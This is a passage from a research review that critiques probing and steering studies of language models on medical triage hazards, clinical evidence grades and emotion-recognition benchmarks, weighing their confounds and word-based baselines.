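| Written by a physician | 132 | 68 |
| Real patient messages | 12 | 188 |

A rule that labels every physician-written case a hazard and every real message benign classifies 320 of 400 messages correctly without using their medical content. It identifies 132 of 144 hazards (a sensitivity of 0.917) and 188 of 256 benign messages (a specificity of 0.734). Its AUROC is the average of those two rates, about 0.83. Qwen's own answers were correct for 281 messages under the original scoring.

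A probe could easily learn this shortcut, because a physician's vignette reads differently from a message to a health programme. The 144 hazards and 256 benign messages form 36,864 pairs, and in two-thirds of them the hazard is physician-written and the benign message is real. A probe that used only the source could rank those pairs correctly, but its overall AUROC would be about 0.83. The actual AUROC was 0.982, so the probe must have used more than the source. At that AUROC, fewer than 700 pairs are in the wrong order. If all of them were among the 8,976 pairs in which a physician wrote both cases, the AUROC for that group would still be above 0.92, but if they were all among the 2,256 pairs of real messages, the AUROC there could be as low as 0.70.

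The probe therefore distinguished hazards from benign cases among the physician's own vignettes. Its performance on real messages, the kind a deployed system would receive, is much less certain. The researchers report Qwen's answers separately by source, but they pool the two sources in their layer-by-layer probe results. With only 12 real hazards, a separate figure for real messages would be imprecise anyway.

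The probe scored 0.964 even at the earliest layer. As with the discharge notes, a signal this strong before the model has done much processing may come largely from the wording. A word-based baseline for each source would show how much of the signal the wording doesn't explain.

### Four attempts to correct the answers

The same researchers made four attempts to turn the probe's success into better answers. Three used Qwen, and the other used Steerling-8B, a model whose makers built 33,732 named medical concepts into its computation so that users can turn each one up or down directly.

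| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections broken |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts switched off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Control: random concepts switched off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: sparse-autoencoder features for hazards turned up | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: correction direction at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: correction direction at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
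| Control: random direction at layer 23, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

In Steerling, switching off the hazard concepts corrected some wrong answers but made a larger number of correct ones wrong, and switching off random concepts had a similar effect. Switching off hazard concepts would not be expected to help a model detect hazards, so these changes look like general disruption.

The researchers found 3,695 autoencoder features that were significantly more or less active on hazards. Setting the strongest ones to their level in correctly detected cases changed no verdicts. The researchers suggest that later layers compensated, but the autoencoder may also have been weak. No ready-made one existed for this model, so they trained their own, and they acknowledge that a larger training set might isolate hazards better. Many of the 3,695 features may also have tracked the source of the message.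 The null result is therefore only weak evidence against autoencoder steering in general.

The last two Qwen interventions use the same method at different layers, though the paper presents them separately as activation patching and a "truthfulness separator vector". Both add the difference between the mean activations for detected and missed hazards, scaled to length 1, one at layer 22 and the other at layer 23. Their results were about as close as expected from a single method, with net gains of 11 and 10 hazards at strength 5 and none at strength 1. The best version, at strength 10, raised the number of detected hazards from 65 to 80 out of 144, but the researchers ran out of computing time before they could test a random direction at that strength.

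Steering can work better than this. In the larger Qwen models, for instance, the disease-group directions moved answers the right way, while random directions did not. Here, the keyword scoring makes even the modest gains uncertain. If about half of the misses were acceptable answers in unlisted words, some of the 19 corrections may be changes of phrasing, from "contact the patient's provider" to "call your doctor". The comparison also covers only the hazards, so steering that made the model recommend a doctor to everyone would look successful because false alarms weren't counted.

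The researchers also report that the hidden state separates detected from missed hazards with an AUROC of 0.814, and they write that the model "knows that it knows". A simpler reading is that the state just before an answer helps predict that answer, as it would in any model, whether or not the model registers its own mistakes.

### From the case text to the answer

The same case can get different advice in a different format, so researchers can vary the format to look for where the answer goes wrong. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) did this with three open models and the 60 benchmark cases in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* The models saw identical clinical text and either chose a letter or answered freely. The study used an earlier set of patient-style messages, eight of which the replication team later replaced because of a physician's review.

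Answering in free text instead of with a letter raised Gemma 3 4B's accuracy from 55% to 72%. It lowered Gemma 3 12B's accuracy from 82% to 72% and Qwen3-8B's by about seven points, though the Qwen3-8B drop is small enough to be chance. Accuracy might differ between formats because requiring a letter changes how a model processes the case. Alternatively, the model might process the case the same way in both formats but go wrong when it converts the result into an answer.

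Fraile Navarro and colleagues trained probes to identify the 28 cases for which the emergency department was an acceptable or required level of care. They trained them once on hidden states from the case text and once on the hidden state just before the answer.

| Model | Case text (letter / free text) | Just before the answer (letter / free text) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.954 / 0.962 | 0.871 / 0.879 |
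| Gemma 3 12B | 0.993 / 0.994 | 0.836 / 0.796 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.999 / 1.000 | 0.525 / 0.485 |

Fraile Navarro and colleagues take this as support for the second explanation, that urgency is recoverable while the model reads the case and fades by the time it answers. The instruction to answer with a letter comes after the case, so the model's architecture prevents it from affecting the hidden states on the case text. They acknowledge that this guarantees some of the similarity. A prompt that put the instruction first could still change how the model reads the case.

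The fading happens in both formats, so it can't by itself explain why the answers differ. In Qwen, the probe did no better than guessing at the position just before the model chose a letter, yet the model chose an acceptable letter in 45 of 60 cases, including "monitor at home" for five of the eight mildest. Information about urgency must therefore reach that position by the last layer. The probe had only 60 cases to learn from and read a single layer, so it either missed the information or read too early a layer.

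The near-perfect scores on the case text may be inflated as well. Every scenario in the benchmark appears twice, with and without findings, and the two versions largely share their wording and correct triage level. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested the probe on cases left out of its training. Unless they left out both versions of a scenario together, the probe was trained on one version and tested on the other.

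Gemma 3 4B is the closest example of a model whose answers miss emergencies that can be recovered from inside it. It never chose the emergency department for any of the four clear emergencies in any scored format. The probe's AUROC of 0.954 means it must have ranked those four above the milder cases in at least two-thirds of comparisons, so it did not miss them too.

The order of the options explains much of Gemma 3 4B's trouble with answering by letter. When the researchers tried the 23 other possible orders of the benchmark's four options, its accuracy rose from 55.0% to 69.8%, close to its free-text score. The original order had lowered accuracy in combination with the model's preference for "see a doctor in the next few weeks", which it chose in most of the cases that it got right only in free text. Shuffling changed little in the other two models, and a gap of five to seven points between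 letter and free-text answers remained. None of the three models simply favored a particular letter; they mostly chose the same advice whichever letter it had.

Similarly, three sparse-autoencoder features that respond to medical text were active on the case but inactive just before the answer letter. In the two Gemma models, features that peak on the answer instructions accounted for over 91% of the direct influence on the choice of letter. But the three medical features only distinguish medical from non-medical text, so their inactivity is weak evidence about urgency. In all 60 cases, the output of a separate tool that puts hidden states into words still included medical content just before the letter, as a secondary topic.

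These results don't show that the fading causes the errors. When the researchers removed or steered the features that differed most between formats, at most 2 of 60 letter answers changed. They note that this matches the failed interventions in the Medicaid messages. They plan to copy hidden states between formats next.

### Hidden knowledge on a single scale

Work on general knowledge has a cleaner way to compare what a model holds with what it states. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge by ranking. Take a question, collect plausible answers, and pair each correct one with each wrong one. Then

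K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

The score can be external, such as the probability that the model would write the answer, or internal, such as the output of a probe on the hidden state. Hidden knowledge exists if some internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by more than chance variation. Because K is the measure for both kinds of score, the difference between their averages is meaningful.

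One question in the study was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. Two of the six candidate answers were correct ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four were wrong, which gives eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Gemma 2 9B's probability of writing each answer ranked three pairs correctly. Its probability of writing "True" when shown each answer ranked five correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly.

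Gekhman and colleagues tested three models on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The probe beat the best external score in all three, by a relative average of 40%, ranging from 14% in Llama 3 8B to 57% in Gemma. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

This hidden knowledge was hard to use. The models' ordinary answers were right 21.2% of the time. Using the probe to select from 1,000 sampled answers raised this to only 23.7%, because the sample often didn't include the right answer. When the researchers added the right answer to the sample by hand, accuracy rose to 32.0%.

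Gekhman and colleagues' evidence is stronger than that of the triage studies, because their probe has to rank answers to the same question. They also chose kinds of questions whose answers are hard to guess, although a name like "Volvo B58" hints at the maker. But the definition requires the internal score to beat all external ones, and they could try only three. They also trained the probe on questions of the same four kinds, while the external scores involved no training, so part of the probe's lead may come from learning what a good answer to such questions looks like.

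In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), probes best distinguished right answers from wrong ones at the tokens that contain the answer, such as the name of a city in a longer sentence. Probes also found a strong signal immediately after the prompt, perhaps reflecting how well the model could answer the question at all, which weakened as the model wrote until it reached the answer. Triage researchers could therefore probe both the words that give the advice and the model's state before it replies. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026), which covers 12 models, distinguishes between signals that depend on information from the question and signals that come from the generated answer alone. The second kind may reflect how plausible an answer sounds more than what the model knows about the question.

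Researchers could apply the ranking definition to triage. For each patient, they would score "go to the emergency department now" against the less urgent options, once with a probe and once with the model's own probabilities, and count how often each method ranks the right advice first. Because all the options for a patient would come with the same message, differences between physician-written and real messages would not affect the comparison. The probe would still need to be compared with a word-based baseline, because the signs of an emergency are usually in the text.

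## Strength of clinical evidence: a signal mostly present in the wording

The study of hazards in Medicaid messages did not compare its probe with a word-based baseline. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, made that comparison for probes of how strongly research supports a medical claim. The probes recovered some of this information from all 22 models tested, although the models failed to state it when asked. But a classifier given only the words outperformed every probe.

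### Strong evidence and true claims

The US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that grades preventive care, gives its top grade, A, when it is highly certain that a service has a substantial net benefit. Screening for syphilis in pregnancy has an A. Tayebi Arasteh's lowest grade includes the claim "Polished surfaces showed insignificantly higher surface roughness than glazed surfaces", which rests on a single trial.

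Grading systems usually judge a whole body of studies rather than a single sentence. Under GRADE, which *GUIDE* (2026) applies with the help of AI agents, raters consider whether flaws in the studies could bias the results, whether the studies address the question directly, how precise the estimates are and whether the results agree.

The strength of the evidence for a claim is different from whether the claim is true, because a small, weak trial can reach the right answer and evidence that looks good can mislead. In the 1990s, observational studies linked bypass surgery on a beating heart with better early results, and surgeons began using the method again. A randomised trial of 2,203 patients later found that more patients died within five years of this surgery than of surgery with a heart-lung machine. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez,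 Haslam and colleagues, 2019) collected 396 such "medical reversals", established practices that trials found to be no better than an earlier or lesser standard of care.

### A corpus in which grade follows source

Tayebi Arasteh compiled 45,134 claims from six public sources and put 20,611 of them on a four-level scale.

| Source | Claims | Median words | High | Moderate | Low | Very low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
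| Trialstreamer (database of trial reports) | 19,870 | 22 | 0 | 4,970 | 9,945 | 4,955 |
| Medical reversals | 395 | 130 | 395 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Community Preventive Services Task Force | 224 | 15 | 106 | 68 | 50 | 0 |
| US Preventive Services Task Force | 122 | 9 | 12 | 35 | 7 | 68 |
| Evidence Inference (trial results) | 19,670 | 15 | – | – | – | – |
| EBM-NLP (trial abstracts) | 4,853 | 24 | – | – | – | – |

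Trialstreamer supplies 96% of the graded claims but none of those graded high. Most of the claims graded high are reversals, which are about six times as long as a typical Trialstreamer claim. The community task force's claims all follow one template, "… is an effective community health intervention for …". A classifier can therefore distinguish the grades fairly well by recognising each claim's source.

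The reversals also have a labeling problem. The one that Tayebi Arasteh prints in full describes a trial of lockable pesticide boxes in Sri Lanka, reports that they did not reduce self-poisoning, and ends "This is a reversal of lockable storage containers to reduce self-poisoning". The corpus labels this text "high" and "false". Those labels fit the old belief that the boxes work, but the models were given text that contradicts that belief and accurately reports the trial.

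Even for the old beliefs, "high" is only a default rating, and it doesn't fit at least two of the practices on the list of reversals. Herrera-Perez and colleagues note that stroke guidelines recommended compression stockings although trials in patients with acute stroke were lacking. The World Health Organization had judged the evidence on vitamin A for newborns insufficient for a recommendation.

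For Trialstreamer, the grade comes from an automated estimate of each trial's risk of bias. The top quarter of trials became moderate, the middle half low and the bottom quarter very low. *Trialstreamer* (Marshall, Nye and colleagues, 2020) computes this estimate with a logistic regression on the words and short phrases in a trial's title and abstract. The estimate agrees fairly well with human assessments (an AUROC of 0.80), and Marshall and colleagues intended it for ranking search results. So for 96% of the graded claims, the "strength of evidence" a probe has to predict comes from a score that another program computed from word counts.

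The official grades don't correspond consistently to levels of evidence either. The US Preventive Services Task Force gives a D when it has moderate or high certainty that a service has no net benefit, and an "I statement" when the evidence is insufficient. Tayebi Arasteh maps both to very low. In the community task force's findings, however, insufficient evidence counts as low, and strong evidence against a programme counts as high.

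### What the probes recovered

The 22 open models had between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters. Twelve were general models, six had extra medical training, and four were reasoning models that had learned from the written reasoning of other systems. Each model read a claim, and a linear probe converted the hidden state at the last token into a probability for each of the four grades. The expected grade is then

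s = 4·p(high) + 3·p(moderate) + 2·p(low) + 1·p(very low)

Suppose the probe gives one claim the probabilities 0.05, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.20, in that order. Its expected grade is 0.20 + 0.75 + 1.00 + 0.20 = 2.15. A second claim, with probabilities 0.02, 0.13, 0.45 and 0.40, has an expected grade of 1.77. "Low" is the most likely grade for both claims, but the first ranks as better supported because its expected grade is higher.

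On 3,093 unseen claims, the probes had a median AUROC of 71.8 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 44.8 after shuffling the labels. Larger models did no better. In the Qwen3 family, the score fell from 75.7 in the smallest model to 70.4 at 14 billion parameters, then rose to 72.5 at 32 billion. Reasoning models scored lowest, 2.2 points below the others on average, and medical training made no reliable difference.

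The 71.8 is the unweighted average of four scores, each measuring how well a probe tells one grade from the rest. Only 77 of the test claims are graded high, but the score for identifying them makes up a quarter of the average, and their length and stock phrases make them easy to spot. If a probe identified them perfectly, the other three scores would have to average only 62.4 ((4 × 71.8 − 100) / 3), which is close to the 59.9 that Tayebi Arasteh found when testing within a single source.

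### What the models said

When asked to choose one of the four grades, the models had a median accuracy of 22.2%, and 21.8% after seeing eight solved examples. Random guessing would give 25%. The probes scored 47.1% on the same claims, about 25 points higher than the models' answers.

Accuracy exaggerates the gap between the probes and the models' own grades, because 48.5% of the test claims are graded low. A program that always answered "low" would beat the typical probe. The probes could learn how common each grade was from 14,425 training claims, while the models did not have this information. Tayebi Arasteh also excluded models that gave the same grade more than 80% of the time and describes this as conservative, but a model that always answered "low" would have closed the gap.

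Giving the same grade every time doesn't improve rank correlation, and the probes still did better than the models' own grades on this measure. The probes' expected grade had a median correlation of 0.342 with the labels, compared with −0.034 for the models' own grades without examples and 0.075 with them.

It is less clear that the models should have done better. The sentence about polished surfaces doesn't include how many samples the researchers tested or how they assigned them, so a human expert would have little basis for rating it. No one could guess that "moderate" meant the top quarter of an automated score, either. Models do better when asked to judge trials rather than isolated sentences. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* (2025) found that the model's ratings agreed with human reviewers' ratings more often than expected by chance. *Evaluating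 large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (2026) cites accuracy above 85% with a simple checklist, but poor results with the more complex RoB 2 tool.

### Words alone do better

The word-based baseline was a logistic classifier that used counts of words and short letter sequences and gave more weight to rarer ones. Its AUROC was 78.9, higher than those of all 22 probes, which ranged from 69.5 to 75.7.

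A probe that scores lower than the words alone could still pick up information that the words lack. Tayebi Arasteh tested this using the logic of *Conditional probing* (2021), which gives two classifiers the baseline's information and adds the hidden states to only one of them, so that the hidden states can help only if they contain something new. The combined classifier scored 5.6 points lower on average than the words alone, and it did not do better in any model.

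That drop is odd, because the combined classifier could have given the hidden states no weight and lost nothing. It must have overfitted to chance patterns in the training claims, so the result is weaker evidence than it looks that the hidden states add nothing to the wording. Overfitting might also explain why the probes did worse in larger models, whose hidden states contain more numbers. Tayebi Arasteh suggests instead that the hidden states of larger models are further removed from the surface wording.

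A second check compared pairs of claims with different grades. The word-based score put the better-supported claim first more often than the probe did, by 8 to 9 points, whether or not the claims had similar wording. Pairs with nearly identical wording but different grades would be the decisive test, but the corpus has almost none.

The probe beat a classifier built on length, hedging words and rare vocabulary by 11.3 points, so it picked up more than those three features. After Tayebi Arasteh removed what the word-based score could explain, the probe's expected grade still had a correlation of 0.114 with the label. The study reports that this correlation was not significant in any of the models, which is puzzling because a correlation of that size across 3,093 claims would normally be well beyond chance. The probe may still detect a small signal beyond the word counts.

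Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, offers a way to think about such comparisons. Garg places each probe score between a floor, which is what simple inputs already predict, and a ceiling, which is the most that the full input could predict:

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg's formula uses a different score, but the same reasoning applies. With the word-based classifier as the floor, the probes score below the floor. If one sentence of an abstract contains almost no information about how researchers ran the trial, the ceiling is hardly above the floor, and no model could show that it had understood more than the words. Garg re-tested four well-known claims about what language models represent and found that the text itself largely explained some of them, while others held up.

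Probes can pass this kind of test when the material includes examples that separate wording from meaning. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to predict what a request requires, such as looking something up or changing a record, then tested them on 220 requests with misleading wording. One mentions a report called "Current Stock", which suggests a live inventory check, but the request already contains the number it asks for. The probes beat the best text-based baseline by 20 to 24 points on these requests. In the main test, the models were much worse than the probes at stating what a request required. A medical version would need tentatively worded claims with strong evidence and confidently worded claims with little evidence.

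### New topics and new grading systems

Probes that detect evidence strength in general should also work on claims from a grading system they weren't trained on. Tayebi Arasteh tested this with the three grading systems (the two task forces and Trialstreamer), training the probes on two and testing them on the third. The median AUROC was 52.0, slightly below the result with shuffled labels.

On new medical topics the median score was 58.0, but scores ranged from 38.7 for excessive alcohol use to 100 for cardiovascular disease. The high scores occurred on topics whose claims came from a single source with its own pattern of grades, so the probe could score well by recognising the source.

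The probes may have failed on new grading systems because they learned only the vocabulary of their training sources, or because the three systems measure different things. When insufficient evidence is graded low in one system and very low in another, even a perfect judge of evidence would transfer badly between them. The claims from the US Preventive Services Task Force are the most interesting because they name only a service and a group of people. "Screening for genital herpes infection" contains no finding or hedging, so predicting its grade would require information the model learned in training. The corpus has only 122 such claims, too few for a good test of whether the model encodes that information.

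### Truth and steering

Grade and truth are correlated in the corpus, so a probe for grade might be detecting truth instead. Tayebi Arasteh therefore built a set with equal numbers of true and false claims at each of two grades, with 2,000 of each at low grade and 117 of each at high grade. The low-grade claims came mainly from Evidence Inference and pair a trial's result, such as "Vitamin A significantly increases serum iron compared with placebo", with its opposite. On this set, the grade direction predicted truth with an AUROC of 50.4, no better than guessing.

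Tayebi Arasteh concludes that evidence strength and truth are separate inside the models. The probes were not simply detecting truth, but the stronger conclusion holds only if the grade direction measures evidence strength and the truth direction measures truth. The grade direction separated high-grade from low-grade claims almost perfectly (99.9), probably because the two grades came from different sources. A probe for truth within the low grade reached only 58.5 in a test on 34 claims, perhaps because few models would have learned the results of obscure trials. The two directions were also at right angles, but this is weak evidence because almost any two unrelated directions are at right angles in a space with thousands of dimensions.

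Tayebi Arasteh pushed the hidden state of six models along the grade direction and measured how much certainty the models expressed, but not which grade they chose. The effect was larger than that of random directions in three models and smaller in the other three, so the experiment does not show that steering improved the models' judgement. Tayebi Arasteh steered at the layer where the probe read best, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues found is not necessarily a good place to intervene. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) report a similar split between detection and control. They could detect invented answers to medical questions with a probe in four open models, but could not control them through the same internal signals.

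### Does a signal in the wording count as encoding?

Tayebi Arasteh accepts that the signal comes largely from wording, but argues that the models still contain information they do not express, and that their poor grades are partly due to this failure of expression. This resembles the hidden knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues found for general facts. A sceptic would answer that the probe detects wording anyone could see in the claim, and that the models contain no hidden information.

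If the models have a concept of evidence strength that they fail to express, probes should still work on reworded claims and on claims from new sources. If the probes detect only wording, they should fail on reworded claims, a text classifier should do at least as well as the probes, and larger models should have no particular advantage. Nobody has yet tested reworded versions of these claims, but the other results favour the wording explanation. Tayebi Arasteh suggests that better prompts or light fine-tuning might get the models to state the grade. Successful fine-tuning wouldn't show which explanation is right, though, because the model could learn the same verbal cues as the text classifier.

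Some knowledge of words is real knowledge, since someone who treats "a pilot study in twelve patients" as a warning has understood something about evidence. How well a classifier can do from words alone depends on the concept. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a word-based classifier detected toxic messages and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards with AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98, but did less well on sentiment, where negative words can form praise, as in "not bad". When Pimentel and colleagues found that individual words supply most of the information about parts of speech, they concluded that the task was poorly suited to probing, not that the model lacked knowledge of grammar.

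Evidence grades can also be recovered from the models' hidden states, but they are easier to recover from the text. Judged by ease of extraction, the models have not made the grades more accessible, at least at the last token, where the probes were applied. In this corpus, many of the words that help predict the grade identify a source or feed an automated score, and they reveal little about the quality of the research.

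### Flagging weak claims

Tayebi Arasteh also trained probes to flag claims with low or very low grades so that a clinician could check them. The probes had a median AUROC of 69.2 and a median accuracy of 70.6%. Flagging every claim would have been more accurate, since 72.9% of the test claims were weak, but a clinician would then have had to check them all.

Which reading is correct hardly matters for this purpose. Tayebi Arasteh says that a plain text classifier does about as well, but gives no figure. A hospital would probably prefer a text classifier because it is cheaper and also works on the output of closed models, whose hidden states outsiders cannot see. Hidden states would be worth using only if they worked better on new wording, and the transfer results don't suggest that they do. A chatbot's answers to patients are worded differently from both trial abstracts and a task force's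 template, so either kind of flag would need to be tested again on such answers.

Grading the studies themselves avoids depending on how a claim is worded. Fierce Healthcare reported in July 2026 on EvidenceGrade, a feature from the medical AI company OpenEvidence. The company says the feature retrieves the relevant papers and scores them on study design, consistency, precision and how directly they apply to the question.

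## Questions about other people's emotions

Research on emotion in language models also began by studying their answers. Researchers describe a situation, ask a model what someone in it feels, and compare the reply with an answer key. No laboratory test can show whether a man was angry or embarrassed, so a model's score depends heavily on who wrote the key.

### ChatGPT in 2023

*Will Affective Computing Emerge from Foundation Models and General AI?* (Amin, Cambria and Schuller, 2023) tested whether ChatGPT could identify emotion and related traits in text without training for the task. The researchers entered the texts by hand, one at a time, and compared ChatGPT's guesses with those of three classifiers trained on labelled examples. The first used the small language model RoBERTa, the second averaged fixed word vectors, and the third only counted words. The table gives the percentage correct.

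| Task | ChatGPT | RoBERTa | Word vectors | Word counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative tweets | 85.5 | 85.0 | 79.4 | 82.5 |
| Suicidal tendency in Reddit posts | 92.7 | 97.4 | 92.1 | 92.7 |
| Personality (average of five traits) | 50.2 | 65.0 | 62.4 | 57.0 |

ChatGPT did best on the tweets, but its small lead over the word-counting model could be due to chance. In the suicide task, posts from the forums SuicideWatch and depression counted as suicidal, and posts from a forum for teenagers did not. A classifier could do well by recognising each forum's topics, so even a score of 97.4% is weak evidence that a model can judge a person's risk. On personality, RoBERTa was right about agreeableness 67.4% of the time, barely more than the 66.8% it would have scored by always answering "high".

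In *Refashioning Emotion Recognition Modelling*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT, Claude and Bing Chat on seven sets of English and Chinese texts. Given a few solved examples, Claude classified 95.9% of film-review sentences correctly, compared with 94.2% for the best specialised model. The chatbots did worse on lines from the sitcom *Friends*, which raters had sorted into seven emotions. A specialised model classified 81.3% of these lines correctly, and ChatGPT managed 72.3% at best. When Claude was given the whole conversation, it recognised 81% of the fearful lines, far more than the specialised models did, but it also labelled half of the neutral lines as emotional.

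### Amy's college application

A model can recognise a positive tweet mostly by its words. For *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (2024), Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues wanted questions that require reasoning about a person's goals and beliefs. They started from appraisal theory, which holds that an emotion depends on how someone evaluates an event, for instance whether it serves their goals and whether they had any control over it.

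In the template, an outcome and two appraisals (a goal and a belief about control) together cause an emotion. In half of the items, the emotion also causes a facial expression, shown as a picture. For each of 20 stories, a language model wrote two outcomes, two goals and two beliefs about control, but it did not have to decide what anyone felt. A program combined these into eight versions of each story. Hiding one of the four elements at a time gives 32 questions per story, or 1,280 in total, counting items with and without faces.

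In one story, Amy has applied to a local state college and a private one. The state college accepts her, the private college rejects her, and she believes she could influence the decision. If she is joyful, she must have wanted the state college. If she is frustrated, she must have wanted the private one. If she is frustrated and the colleges' decisions are swapped, she must have wanted the state college. A model therefore needs both the outcome and the emotion word to infer her goal. The question about control is easier because the emotion word is enough to answer it. In the researchers' scheme, joyful and frustrated people believe they had control, while grateful and disappointed people don't.

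Gandhi and colleagues planned to take the correct answers from theory, but 567 people who answered the questions often disagreed with it. In stories about whether an outcome was safe and expected, the emotion expected from the theory matched the majority's choice only 41% of the time. The researchers therefore counted the most common human answer as correct. They scored each person by how often that person's choice matched the majority choice among the others.

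| What had to be inferred (text only) | Guessing | People | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion, in goal and control stories | 25% | 64.0% | 62.3% |
| Outcome, in the same stories | 50% | 91.7% | 87.0% |
| Belief about control | 50% | 72.8% | 86.8% |
| Outcome, in safety and expectedness stories | 50% | 76.1% | 89.2% |
| Whether the person felt safe | 50% | 70.3% | 60.9% |

A model can score higher than the human participants by choosing the most common human answer more often than a typical participant does. If 14 of 20 people choose "disappointed" and six choose "frustrated", the people score 70% on that question, while a model that answers "disappointed" scores 100%. A model can also match the human score while often missing the most common answer, as Claude did on more than a third of the emotion questions.

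Asking the models to reason step by step raised their agreement with the majority by an average of 6.9 points. The items were new, so the models couldn't have memorised them. The results are good evidence that the 2024 models could combine goals, outcomes and emotions in simple stories.

### Standard tests of emotional intelligence

Psychologists were testing how well people understand emotions long before chatbots existed. In one of these tests, people write how fictional characters would feel. ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard each scored 97 on it, according to *Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions*, compared with averages of 56 for French men and 59 for French women.

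In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (2025), Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro gave six models five multiple-choice tests, ten times each. In a typical question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses whether Alfonso most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The researchers compared the models with the people on whom the developers first tried the tests, and later gave the tests to new participants, using short versions of the first two.

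| Test | What the test-taker chooses | Basis of the key | Models | Original participants | New participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | Best action for an upset person | Expert opinion | 78% | 52% | 69% |
| STEU | Emotion someone most likely feels | Appraisal theory | 78% | 60% | 63% |
| GEMOK-Blends | Pair of emotions in a longer story | Theory and research on emotional cues | 85% | 67% | 68% |
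| GECo Regulation | Two thoughts they would have themselves | Research on coping | 86% | 56% | 54% |
| GECo Management | What they would do about someone's emotion | Conflict-management theory | 75% | 45% | 54% |
| Average | | | 81% | 56% | 62% |

The models' 25-point lead in the averages shrinks to 19 points against the new participants. The two GECo tests are also an odd way to compare people with models, because they ask people what they would think or do. In one question, a boss complains about neglected projects just after the test-taker has finished an important one. A person who honestly says they would brood about the boss's unfairness loses marks, even if they know that brooding doesn't help. Picking two of the four thoughts at random would earn 50% on average, hardly less than people scored. The models have no habits of brooding to report, and according to Schlegel and colleagues,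 the models' instructions asked for the correct option.

On the other three tests, the models averaged about 80% and the new participants 67%. The models still have a clear lead, but these tests measure agreement with experts and theorists. Gandhi and colleagues' results show that theory can be far from what most people would say, so a model could score higher on a theory-based test because it has learned the theory.

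### Published items and new ones

The full item lists for the first three tests are online, so the models may have seen them in training, as with leaked medical exam questions. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) proposes checking this directly by giving a model only a questionnaire's name and an item number and asking it to write the item. Schlegel and colleagues' results allow a weaker check, because the models scored highest on GECo Regulation, whose items are under copyright. Memorised items therefore probably don't explain the models' whole lead, although a model familiar with ordinary advice on coping could recognise the helpful thoughts without having seen the items.

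Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write 105 new scenarios with answers. They gave the new and original tests to 467 people, who scored 63% on the new items and 62% on the originals. The researchers conclude that the two sets are equally difficult, but this holds only on average. On the STEM, people scored 93% on the new version and 69% on the original. On the GEMOK-Blends, they scored 47% on the new version and 68% on the original. The new STEU was unreliable, with an internal consistency of 0.11, where 1 is perfect. One of its scenarios begins "Chris felt a wave of contentment", which gives away much of the answer to a question about what Chris feels.

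Raters found only 12% of the new scenarios very similar to an original. Writing a workable test item takes some knowledge of emotions, so the experiment supports the claim that ChatGPT-4 has such knowledge. It doesn't answer the objection about memorised items, because only people took the new tests. Two studies published in 2026 address that objection better by testing models on new material.

### Two people, one event

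*Chiaroscuro for Emotions* (Bommana, Saim and Jiang, September 2026) presents 1,000 short scenes in which one event pleases one person and upsets another. The text avoids emotion words. For example, Maya wins a raffle, and Lena, the runner-up, argues with the staff about the posted results. The model being tested chooses one of five positive emotions for Maya and one of five negative ones for Lena. GPT-5.2 wrote the scenes, and two people labelled them.

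GPT-5.5 scored highest of seven models, with an average F-score of 67.3 across the ten emotions, compared with 93.0 for the annotators. However, the annotators were scored against labels they had chosen themselves. They had initially agreed about 86% of the time and settled the other cases by discussion. If each annotator's label was chosen in half of those cases, each would match the final labels 93% of the time. The 86% agreement rate better measures how well one person predicts another's label, and using it reduces GPT-5.5's shortfall from 26 points to about 19.

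GPT-5.5 made few errors about fear, but it chose "relief" for about half of the pleased people, more than twice as often as the annotators did. It recognised only 20% of the cases they labelled as joy. The answer options already showed whether the emotion was positive, so its errors were about fine distinctions, which partly depend on the annotators' habits. A larger version of RoBERTa than the one from 2023 got 69.5% of unseen cases right after training on 800 of the scenes. It presumably learned how these two annotators used words such as "relief" and "joy", which nobody had explained to GPT-5.5. Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024, came within a point of GPT-5.5, so newer models have made little progress on this kind of question.

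### Asking the person who had the emotion

In *CAREBench*, Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026) took the correct answers from the people whose emotions were being judged. They collected 1,000 accounts of real events from people in the United States and Britain, who also reported what they had felt and how they had seen the event. For 500 of the accounts, five other people each read the text and guessed the writer's answers. Six models did the same, and the two strongest compare with the human readers as follows.

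| Measure | Human readers | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative emotions, F-score (higher is better) | 0.564 | 0.639 | 0.630 |
| Positive emotions, F-score (higher is better) | 0.615 | 0.490 | 0.556 |
| Strength of negative emotion, error (lower is better) | 0.324 | 0.237 | 0.251 |
| How the writer saw the event, error (lower is better) | 0.389 | 0.357 | 0.365 |

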